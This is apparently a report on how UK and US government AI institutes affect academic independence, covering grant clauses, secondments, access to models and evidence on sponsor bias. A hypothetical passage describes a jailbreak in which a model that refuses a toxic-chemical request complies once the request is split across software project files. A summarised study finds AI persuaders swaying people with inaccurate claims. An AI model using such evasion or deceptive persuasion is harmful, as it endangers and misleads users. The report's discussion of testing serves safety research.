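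DSIT's agreement follows the Cabinet Office's model grant agreement and, unlike the 2016 clause, distinguishes lobbying from giving evidence or advice. Researchers may not use the grant to pay for lobbying, political activity or petitions for more funding. Despite this ban, they may use it to give evidence to parliamentary committees, respond to relevant public consultations and offer independent, evidence-based advice to government.

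The lobbying clause restricts what researchers may charge to the grant but leaves them free to campaign at their own expense. For example, a computer scientist might find in grant-funded experiments that voluntary testing misses dangerous behaviour. She could spend paid hours telling a parliamentary committee about her results and recommending compulsory tests, as long as this fitted the purpose of the grant. She could not use the grant to hire a firm to press MPs to vote for a bill. An article that combined her results with an appeal for readers to write to their MPs would be harder to classify, so a cautious researcher would write it in her own time.

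A British researcher funded on DSIT's terms is much freer to speak than a member of the NIST consortium. She can describe her project, publish her data and criticise the policy behind the grant, although other clauses in the agreement might worry her university.

### How DSIT can change or end a grant

The university may not change the research it has agreed to do, but DSIT may change the scope of the research or the funding after reasonable written notice. DSIT reviews each grant every month and can then redefine the measures of success or reduce the payment. This flexibility is sensible when an experiment fails and the remaining money could be better spent. It would also allow an official to remove an awkward part of a study, such as a comparison that included a system the government had just bought.

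Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason. The standard terms require three months' notice, but DSIT's covering letter cuts this to 30 working days, or about six weeks. DSIT accepts no liability for the cost of ending researchers' employment, so a university that had hired someone for a year would have to find them other work or pay for the rest of the contract. If the project's managers can't settle a dispute, it goes to senior contacts on both sides, unless it concerns DSIT's right to withhold money or terminate the grant.

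DSIT normally pays monthly in arrears, which large universities can manage easily. The grants are also short, which limits how much funding a university can lose if one ends early. Losing a later grant may be the greater worry. UK AISI planned to use the results of the Systemic grants to guide a second phase of larger awards, so researchers had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The agreement also lists events of default, any of which allows DSIT to suspend payments, end the grant or demand back everything it has already paid. One is when any employee of the university "brings the Authority [DSIT] into disrepute". The clause covers employees who don't work on the project and has no exception for academic criticism. On a literal reading, a law professor who accused DSIT of misleading the public about AI could put a colleague's computer science grant at risk.

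DSIT would find it hard to defend such a reading. Evidence-based criticism is normal in academia, and the same agreement allows researchers to publicise results and advise on policy. It also requires DSIT to give the university a chance to fix any default that DSIT thinks can be fixed. But the university can't be certain, so an anxious administrator might ask the law professor to tone down an article.

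Another clause lets DSIT declare a default if the university takes funds from a third party whose activities are likely to damage the reputation of DSIT or the project. DSIT must act reasonably in judging this, but the clause is not limited to funding for the same research, so it could in principle cover a donation to the medical school. DSIT can also refuse to let the university accept additional funding for the project itself, which lets it block money from a developer, or from a foundation that campaigns against its policies.

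The wording may not be final, because the published example still has a margin note on the page that lists the defaults, in which an official asks whether to change or add to something there. UK AISI has told applicants that DSIT's terms are standard and not negotiable, so a university that wants a narrower disrepute clause would probably need others to ask for one too.

### The American dispute over choosing recipients

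In December 2023, within weeks of the US institute's launch, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties, including its chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, questioned NIST about the same kind of decision. They objected in a letter to its director that NIST planned to fund AI safety research at outside organisations but had not announced a competition for the money or explained how it would select the recipients.

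They also believed AI safety researchers too often cited one another's findings without exposing them to criticism from other experts. They wanted NIST to hold recipients to the scientific standards that apply to other federally funded research.

The British programmes largely avoid the first problem, because UK AISI advertised them, published the criteria in advance and announced the Systemic winners by name. Their record on the second is mixed. The outside reviewers of the Systemic grants came from a wide range of fields, and the Alignment Project has brought in economists, mathematicians and physicists who may question the assumptions of AI safety researchers. But the institute's own experts decided which Alignment Project proposals reached the independent panel, so nobody from another field could correct them if they undervalued an unfamiliar approach.

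### The six tests applied

The table covers all three programmes and shows where the Alignment Project differs. The answers on release and ending apply to universities that have signed UKRI's or DSIT's terms, since other funders can set their own.

| Test | Independent of developers? | Independent of the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes for the Systemic grants; less certain for the Alignment Project, where funders may score proposals | Partly: academics propose the research, but UK AISI sets the themes and helps to choose, and DSIT can change the scope |
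| Access | No: developers decide who may use unreleased models, and a grant does not include them | Mostly: academics can use public models, though large experiments may need computing power that the programme supplies |
| Method | Yes, unless a company's own grant terms say otherwise | Mostly: academics design the study, sometimes with advice from the institute |
| Release | Yes: no developer can block publication | Mostly: the Systemic grants require publication, but the Alignment Project may add restrictions case by case |
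| Payment | Yes for the Systemic grants; no for Alignment Project research that a developer pays for | No, except where a private funder pays |
| Ending | Yes: a developer can't terminate the agreement | No: DSIT can end its grants at six weeks' notice |

A grant gives academics far more control over publication than consortium membership does, and it pays for their time. But the money comes from the government, and DSIT's power to end the grant without giving a reason is the main threat to their independence. For a university that wins an Alignment Project award, much depends on which funder signs the agreement. If it is a developer, the university should read the publication and termination clauses as carefully as in any other contract with a company.

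## Academics inside government testing teams

Consortium membership and grants don't give academics access to unreleased models, so those who want to test one usually have to join an institute's own team. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can test for national security risks, because the work requires "access to very sensitive knowledge". Academics who join take on many of an official's duties, some of which continue after they return to their universities.

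### Five ways to work for an institute

Academics can work for an institute without being secondees. Under the definition in Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments*, a secondee remains the university's employee throughout. The University of Oxford's *Secondments* says that Oxford keeps its legal obligations to staff it lends out, and that they usually come back.

| Arrangement | Employer | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who owns the results |
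|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The university | The university, often with repayment from the government | The institute | Depends on the agreement; usually the government |
| Joint appointment | Both | Each pays for its share of the time | Each directs its share | Depends on which job the work belongs to |
| Paid advice | The university | The institute pays a fee | The academic, within the contract | Depends on the contract |
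| Leave of absence | The university holds the post open; the institute may become the employer | The institute, the university or an outside funder | The institute | Usually the government |
| Permanent move | The institute | The institute | The institute | The government |

These are the usual patterns, but a contract can change most of them. Leave may be paid, as on a sabbatical, or unpaid. The UK government's *Talent mobility guidance* calls unpaid leave a career break, in which employer and employee agree to pause the job, salary and benefits.

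Intellectual property causes the most confusion. NIST presumes that the government has rights in inventions its employees make during working hours or with government equipment. But universities often claim their employees' inventions too, and a secondee is still a university employee. An academic with a joint appointment might start writing testing software at the institute and improve it at the university in the same week, so the two employers need to agree in advance who owns it.

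### The American assignment

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US universities lend staff to federal agencies. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, 2006) allow assignments of up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. The academic, the agency and the university sign a written agreement. Either organisation can end the assignment at any time but should, where possible, give 30 days' notice and its reasons.

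To use the scheme, an academic must have held a career post at the university for at least 90 days. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants, which generally rules out the doctoral students who run a professor's experiments.

An academic on assignment is either appointed to the agency or detailed to it. An appointed academic becomes a federal employee for most purposes other than benefits such as pensions. A detailed academic remains a university employee, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the salary. OPM advises that the organisation that benefits more should pay more of the cost.

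According to an article from the American Bar Association, academics on detail may only advise and can't supervise federal staff, whereas appointees face no such limits and no special restrictions on the information they can see. OPM is more permissive about detailees, allowing them, like appointees, to lead projects and assign tasks, but neither group may conduct federal employees' performance reviews. The host agency normally directs the academic's own work. The University of Michigan's *Federal Intergovernmental Personnel Agreements* tells staff to expect the agency to supervise "all aspects" of it.

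Federal ethics law applies to both forms. Under the U.S. Code, even a detailee counts as an agency employee for many criminal statutes, including one on disclosing confidential information and another restricting what people may later do for others in matters they handled as officials. Assignees may not solicit political contributions and must follow the general limits on federal employees' political activity.

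The conflict-of-interest rule could matter most for AI testing. Assignees may not take part in a matter if they, their immediate family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest in it. A professor whose university holds a large research contract with a developer might have to stay out of tests of that developer's models. In the NIST consortium, developers and academics sit in the same working groups. An academic inside government may therefore be more independent of developers in this respect than one who stays on campus.

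### The British secondment

British secondments are based on an agreement between the department and the home organisation. Government Digital and Data expects secondees to follow their own employer's standards as well as the Civil Service Code, the Civil Service Management Code, the Official Secrets Act and the Business Appointment Rules, which govern the jobs people take after leaving government (*Digital Secondments Programme Brochure*, 2026). The Welsh Government (2026) limits secondments to two years in all but exceptional cases, though that policy does not bind UK AISI.

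The Official Secrets Act makes it a crime to disclose certain kinds of official information without authority, such as material that would damage national security or help somebody commit an offence. It applies to people in government and those who have left. The UK's *Civil Service Management Code* (2016) has separate sections on official information and political activities. A seconded professor who writes newspaper columns attacking ministers' AI policy would probably have to stop, or ask permission, until she returned to her university.

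For people below the senior civil service, the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover new jobs for one year after they leave government, or exceptionally for up to two. A lecturer who returns to her university in January may therefore need the department's approval to accept a consultancy in March from the developer whose model she tested. She must also avoid using information from her official work to advance her own or anyone else's private interests.

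Security clearance depends more on the job than on how the academic joins. The UK government has separate pre-appointment checks for inward secondees, and a post that involves classified work would require further checks. An academic who fails or refuses the checks can't do that work under any of the five arrangements.

The terms UK AISI offers have varied. One advertisement, reposted on a job site, offered a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. Another, for research scientists, mentioned secondment only for staff of accredited public bodies at arm's length from ministers, which don't normally include universities. An academic who wanted that job would apparently have had to become a civil servant. The terms are clearer for a fellowship elsewhere in DSIT. C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) promises employers up to £85,000 a year towards a secondee's salary and requires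 a contract that runs past the end of the placement.

### Who has gone inside

The best-documented American case is Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who advised the US institute from April 2024 until 17 January 2025. NIST described him as on "public service leave". In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk given two months after he left, Reich (2025) said that Stanford had "loaned" him to the government, that he had used his sabbatical to work there full time, and that he had cost the government nothing. He also described a law that lets an outside body pay for someone to become a full-time federal employee. He did not name the law, but his description fits the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

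Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024) explains that a university programme for scholars in public service supported part of Reich's leave. He led the institute's work with non-profits, universities and other groups outside government and industry, and did not test models. In the autumn of 2024 he helped to launch an international network of AI safety institutes. He seriously considered staying, but left because he wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on his own projects and did not know what would happen to the institute. Stanford expected him back on full duty that September.

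In September 2023 the UK government announced that Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who led a machine learning group there, would become Research Director of the taskforce that preceded UK AISI. Christ Church, Oxford's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* described him as the college's Tutorial Fellow in Computer Science. The AI Security Institute's undated staff page, *Yarin Gal*, lists him as a Research Director.

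Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, joined the UK AI Safety Institute as Research Director in early 2024. His college, Wadham, announced the appointment in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, wrote in a progress report that Summerfield's remit was societal impacts (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* lists both his professorship and his institute post.

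These notices suggest joint appointments, but none lists either man as a secondee or specifies who pays him, how he divides his time or who owns his work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much either man depends on the government for his income. Publishing the terms would be easy and wouldn't reveal anything about any model.

Others have taken part on looser or less certain terms. David Krueger of Cambridge worked with the British taskforce in a "consultative role", according to BusinessCloud, which doesn't mention a fee. FedScoop reports that Adam Russell, who directed the AI division of a research institute at the University of Southern California, became the US institute's chief vision officer.

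Students also work in government testing teams. Xander Davies leads UK AISI's Red Teaming group while studying for an Oxford doctorate under Gal, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS. This arrangement gives a student access to problems few universities could offer. It could also make it hard to disagree with the employer or the supervisor, if the supervisor is senior at both institutions. The profile does not say whether Gal oversees Davies's work at the institute.

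### What a joint study looks like

Some of the work done across Oxford and UK AISI is published, including *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint to which the team later added follow-up data. Three of its eight authors list both Oxford and UK AISI, including Summerfield, who supervised the project. Two list only UK AISI, and the other three are from Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

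The team tested whether AI models could persuade people better than skilled humans could. In the first three of four experiments, participants in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political. Across all four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

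The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
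| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but it disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait around 90 seconds before each one, as the debaters did. Without these limits, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. It also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

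In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When the team surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a later donation.

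The canvassers and debaters were typing to paid strangers, so the results may not hold in speech or between people who know each other. They are still much better evidence than a developer's claim about its own product, because the samples were large, the main analyses were registered in advance and the humans had strong incentives.

The June study built on earlier work by overlapping teams. Its instruction to the AI persuaders, to provide information, came from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and others published in *Science* in 2025. According to the review of the field in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the experiments in the *Science* paper found that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) has five authors,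 all of whom also appear on the June study. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise it as finding that changing people's attitudes did not reliably change what they did, and that conversations dense with information were less effective at prompting political action. They therefore tested donations separately.

The institute supplied the June study with funding, engineers and staff time. The team tested six commercial models, so the institute apparently did not need to supply secret ones. At about £12 an hour, the participants' time in conversation would have cost roughly £50,000. The canvassers, at £140 an hour, and the debaters' bonuses would have added tens of thousands more. That is a lot for a department, but a university with a good research grant could have afforded it, so the institute's support made the study easier but was not essential.

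An ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and UK AISI's Research Assurance Board approved the research. Either could presumably have stopped the study before it began. The paper doesn't say whether the board also had to approve publication. Even without a formal veto, AISI could probably have prevented the paper from appearing in this form, because five of the authors work there and it controls much of the data. The three authors who work only at universities might have struggled to publish the results alone. The developers had no obvious power to block publication.

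The institute's policy forbids sharing the transcripts with third parties, because many contain personal data and because somebody could use transcripts marked with their persuasive effect to train a more manipulative model. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 examples, along with the data and code needed to reproduce their results. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics, but they cannot read the other conversations to find out, for example, whether the AI flattered people into agreement. Both reasons for the policy are good, and an independent university might have made the same decision, but here a government body made it.

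This paper reports a danger from AI companies' products and contains no demands of ministers, so its publication is only weak evidence that the institute would let academics publish findings that embarrassed the government.

### What returning academics can use

Reich's talk gives some idea of how freely a former insider can speak. He called the way companies test their own models "preposterously immature", worried that the public might mistake the institute's narrow tests for a certificate of safety, and feared that staff cuts might gut the institute by accident. When he discussed whether China should join the international network, he made clear that he was giving his own opinion. He described the company agreements only in general terms and revealed no test results. Reich, a philosopher who worked on outreach, could speak this way fairly easily because most of what he had to say did not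 depend on secrets.

Suppose instead that a computer scientist joins UK AISI on secondment for a year. In November a developer gives her team access to an unreleased model. The model refuses to explain how to make a toxic chemical, but she finds that it will if the user spreads the request across several files of a software project. The team tells the developer. Her secondment ends on 31 December, and the developer releases the model on 1 February with a safety report that doesn't mention the flaw.

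When she returns to the university in January, she can use her new skills to teach students how to design a test, how to work out whether a refusal is reliable, and why a single attempt proves little, using published cases as examples. She can't name the model, describe the flaw or bring her notes with her. She could set an exercise on hiding harmful requests inside ordinary tasks if other researchers had already published the idea, but it would be unwise to set one that happened to reproduce her own attack.

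In February she can use the model like any other customer. If she enters the same request and it works, she has a publishable result, but she found it because she already knew where to look. The government could reasonably object that she had used official information to further her career. Her safest course is to ask the institute for written permission before she tries. If it refuses or doesn't reply, she may be less free to study this model than a colleague who never went to London.

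A seconded academic's doctoral student might independently discover a flaw that she learned about in confidence at the institute. He has signed no confidentiality agreement and should be able to publish the finding, but an outsider could suspect that she tipped him off. She should stay out of the project from the start, and the department should give him another supervisor for it and keep dated records. A small department may have no one else qualified, so the secondment could restrict the student as well as her.

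If the developer has fixed the flaw, the academic's silence does the public relatively little harm. If it hasn't, she knows about a danger that users don't. She can tell the institute, which can press the developer but can't compel it to act. She can also argue publicly that voluntary testing is too weak, as long as she relies on published evidence and leaves out the strongest example she knows.

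A better secondment agreement would settle this before she started. For instance, it could let her publish a summary that left out the attack instructions. She could do so once the developer had fixed the flaw or 90 days after release, unless the institute gave a written security reason to wait longer. UK AISI could offer this only if its own agreement with the developer allowed it. An American academic would find such a clause harder to get while the US institute's reported halt to public model reviews lasts.

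### Skills gained and staff lost

The institutes badly needed academics at first. Hogarth reported in February 2024 that UK AISI had recruited 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In a group that small, one professor could shape a whole research programme. Universities gain when staff return with experience of systems that those staff could not otherwise have examined. The agreement under the American scheme should state how the academic will use the new skills afterwards.

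There seems to be no public count of the academics who have joined either institute, or of how many went back. GAO found that the US government's personnel office lacked complete and accurate data on how often agencies across the government use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Claims that the institutes are draining universities, or sending back better-trained teachers, therefore rest on individual cases.

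Pay gives universities some reason to worry. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advertises £85,000 to £135,000 a year. An earlier AI Safety Institute advertisement gave the same range, with an allowance making up about half of the total, which suggests that ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted the people the institute wanted. The institute also recruits directly for its testing teams. Its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026, promised applicants work "in the heart of the UK government".

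American rules offer universities more protection against losing staff. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment or use the scheme for career changes. It also says the agreement should guarantee a return to the old post or a comparable one. Some academics will still leave, since they can resign and apply for a job like anyone else.

Rich universities can most easily bear the costs of lending staff. Reich was due a sabbatical, so Stanford would have had to do without his teaching anyway, and it had a programme to help pay for his leave. A smaller university that lent its only specialist in AI security without reimbursement would have to cancel courses or find the money for a replacement. If institutes rely on free staff, they will tend to get them from universities that can afford to lend them. Reimbursing the full salary would allow more universities to lend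 staff, but would also make the academic's work depend on government money.

### The six tests applied

The table covers an academic who works in a government testing team and keeps a university post.

| Test | Independent of developers? | Independent of the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Mostly: developers don't assign the team's work, though they can limit what it examines | No: the institute sets the academic's tasks |
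| Access | No: developers lend unreleased models voluntarily | No: the institute decides who on its staff may use them |
| Method | Mostly: the team designs the tests within the access it receives | Partly: a senior academic may have great influence, but the institute has the final say |
| Release | Partly: developers can expect the team to protect their confidential information | No: the institute decides what the academic may publish |
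| Payment | Yes | No if the government pays or reimburses the salary; yes if the university bears the cost |
| Ending | Yes: a developer can withdraw its model but can't dismiss the academic | Mostly: the institute can end the assignment, but the university post remains |

A secondee's guaranteed university post protects her if she objects to the institute's conduct. She could resign in protest and return to teaching, while a career official who resigned would lose her income. But the secondee would still be bound by confidentiality, so she could say that she had left but not explain why.

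A senior academic, such as a research director, may choose the questions that other people investigate, which gives him more control over the work than most grant holders have. It also makes him partly responsible for the institute's decisions, including any decision not to publish. Readers should treat his public defence of the institute as they would any official's, even if the byline gives only his university.

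## Does working through the state strengthen academic independence?

An academic on a government testing team can examine models that few universities could obtain, but usually can't publish the results without permission. People disagree about whether such arrangements make academics more independent. Most of the published arguments are about the institutes and need to be extended a little to cover universities.

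### The case for the state route

Mint's *AI oversight*, a reprinted Bloomberg Opinion column, defends UK AISI as an assessor that "lacks commercial conflicts of interest" and that sits at a distance from Silicon Valley's money and ideas. Its author thinks the heads of AI companies shouldn't be the only people who choose their examiners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, add that Britain is not an AI superpower, so its institute can act as an honest broker between countries that are. Applied to universities, the argument runs:

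1. Serious assessment of frontier AI needs access that developers control.
2. Governments obtain access that universities cannot.
3. Universities that work with an institute share its access.
4. The institute's interests differ from the developers'.
5. Therefore academics who work through an institute can assess frontier AI more independently of developers than academics who work alone.

### How much assessment needs special access

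A lot of useful assessment needs no special access. Oxford and UK AISI researchers used commercial models when they compared AI with human persuaders. A study of how a local council uses a chatbot needs the council's cooperation more than the developer's.

Academics can also download and test open-weight models. They can remove the safeguards themselves, and the developer can't take back their copy if it dislikes the results. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Academics can therefore estimate, without anyone's permission, how much the best closed models could have helped a hacker about half a year ago.

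A half-year delay is too long for anyone who wants to stop a dangerous release. The institute measured the gap only for cyber tasks, and it may be wider in chemistry or biology. Tests of an open model also can't show how well a company's own safeguards work, or whether the company would notice if its AI agents misbehaved. Developers control the access needed to answer those questions. Academics studying other questions lose little by staying away from the institutes.

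### What governments can obtain

In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Universities rarely get such early access to models.

The same article describes how quickly such access can disappear. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, though similar American bodies had been able to test it. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from British testers until US authorities had examined them. A senior US official explained, "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

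It is unclear how much access Britain lost. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1. On Mythos, NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had the model. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic stated the restriction without giving a reason.

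Britain got its access back by means that no university has. The government held talks with Washington, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a recent summit with King Charles had helped ministers talk to technology executives. A developer also risks more by refusing a government than by refusing a professor, because a government can pass laws and take its business elsewhere.

Governments therefore get more than universities, but those outside the United States can't count on it. Narayan himself said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

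### Who shares the institute's access

As far as outsiders can tell, consortium members don't share the government's access to the models it tests. They have real influence over the tests because they help design the methods, but NIST can overrule them, and they can't check how well a method worked on a model they never saw.

**Grant holders** don't share it either, though they may benefit indirectly. The UK AISI expert who advises a project may know from confidential testing which problems are worth studying, and could steer an academic towards one without revealing a secret. UK AISI also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for evaluating models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. But a university can download Inspect without a grant.

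Secondees share the institute's access for as long as the institute has it. An academic on the London team in September 2026 would have lost any access that the institute lost, while her colleagues at the university never had that access.

The argument from access therefore applies only to a small number of people inside government, not to the much larger number who join a consortium or win a grant. A British grant holder may still be more independent of developers than a colleague who takes their money, but that is because of how she is funded, not because she has better access.

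### Whether institutes and developers want the same things

An institute that relies on developers for voluntary access has a reason to keep them happy. If it publishes a damaging report, the developer may send its next model late or allow less time to test it. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, though outsiders would struggle to detect it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, which suggests that its testers are not lenient with the companies. But a developer usually welcomes a private report of a flaw it can fix. The institute's and the developer's interests diverge when a finding ought to delay a launch or reach the developer's customers, and the number of flaws reported is weak evidence of how the institute acts in those cases.

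The British government also wants things from AI companies besides access. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, signed an agreement that OpenAI (2025) presented as a way to deliver "AI-driven growth". The text, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), covers three subjects:

- **Public services:** The two sides will look for uses of advanced AI across government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education.
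- **Investment:** They may explore a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI infrastructure, and in developing research facilities.
- **Security:** They may expand OpenAI's partnership with UK AISI, share more technical information and consider joint safety research.

The government had other partners besides OpenAI. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reported that the civil service would have access to tools from the three most prominent AI developers. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* had reported a partnership with Anthropic alongside the institute's change of name that February. UK AISI also has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind. DSIT was seeking OpenAI's investment while employing the people who tested OpenAI's models.

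Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* described the worry that regulators who depend on a company's tools will be "more inclined to favor the company in policy decisions". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the industry, raised a related concern when UK AISI changed its name and announced work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, she welcomed the prospect of research into the risks of military AI. But she warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

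The agreement with OpenAI is weaker than these worries might suggest, because it is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves future purchasing decisions open. Engadget points out that the government could accept a rival offer from Anthropic. Dealing with several competitors gives each of them less power over ministers.

A government that is about to buy an AI system has good reason to learn about its faults. That incentive changes once departments have installed the system and ministers have praised it, because a fault would then embarrass the government. UK AISI mostly avoids this conflict by not studying the faults most likely to cause it. It tests whether a model could help make a weapon, which the government has every reason to want to know, and since 2025 it has not focused on bias. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that the fact-checking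 charity Full Fact called that change "disappointing".

Staff at the institute don't seem to have adopted the AI industry's outlook, even though many used to work in the industry. The columnist in Mint reports that they privately express concern about new AI systems and that many want more government intervention. The evidence is second-hand because strict non-disclosure agreements stop staff from speaking openly. Wanting more intervention also doesn't clearly distinguish them from their former employers, since the heads of several AI companies say they want more regulation too.

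UK AISI could acquire a commercial interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British firms that test AI systems win business in a domestic market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. The institute would then want the firms' customers, including developers, to keep buying.

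The US institute's interests overlap more openly with the industry's, because its stated mission includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, traces the problem to the institute's beginnings inside the Commerce Department. She attended the November 2023 workshop at which NIST gathered ideas for the consortium, and asked for concerns such as discrimination to be part of every working group. NIST did not do this, and it turned a proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security.

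An academic can rely most on an institute's independence from developers when the question is whether a model poses a severe security risk. That independence is much weaker when the question is about the economic and social effects of products that the government buys or promotes.

### The case against the state route

Oduro thinks that national security and industrial policy now decide what the American and British institutes study, and that research on discrimination suffers as a result. In public health, Holman (2008), in *An end to suppressing public health information*, made a more general point about contracts. Medical journals rightly object when a drug company can veto a researcher's paper, and the Australian researcher D'Arcy Holman argued that they should object just as much when the veto belongs to a government agency. Together these criticisms suggest a second argument:

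1. Whoever controls money, access or release can influence findings.
2. Governments have interests of their own in AI.
3. Universities' contracts with the institutes leave those interests unchecked.
4. Therefore academics who work through an institute replace dependence on developers with dependence on government.

The argument for working through the state can hold even if academics become less independent of ministers, because they could still become more independent of OpenAI.

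### Evidence from medical research on industry money

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsors influence findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

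The review expresses its main results as risk ratios. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Papers combined | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
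| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

For example, if 50 out of 100 independently sponsored trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored trials would. The figures on harms are too uncertain to show whether there is a difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

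On the usual checks, the industry studies were about as sound as the others in how they assigned patients to treatments and followed them up, and they more often kept participants and researchers unaware of who had received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias enters in ways these checks don't detect. A company might, for instance, compare its drug with a weak alternative. It might also pay mainly for trials it expects to succeed, which would raise the proportion of favorable results even if no individual trial were distorted.

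Sponsorship doesn't always push results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, an analysis of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits in studies that industry did not sponsor. The industry-sponsored studies still drew conclusions favouring the drug more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 of the others), although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

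The lesson applies well to a developer that pays for tests of its own model. Like a drug company, the developer owns the product being tested, so readers should trust the test results more than the summary. But the size of the effect can't be applied to AI testing, because the field has no comparable collection of thousands of similar trials.

The review groups public funders with the sponsors whose studies were less favourable to the product, so it does not show that government money distorts research either. This supports working through the state when the government has no stake in the product. When it does, research on governments provides better evidence.

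### Evidence on suppression by governments

In August 2006 Yazahmeidi and Holman surveyed 302 public health academics at 17 Australian universities. Holman reports that 64 (21%) said government agencies had suppressed their research, in a total of 85 instances. Suppression included asking for a softer version of the results, delaying publication and forbidding it. In 48% of cases, the affected researchers believed the agency had acted because the work drew attention to failings in health services. They said the agency succeeded 87% of the time.

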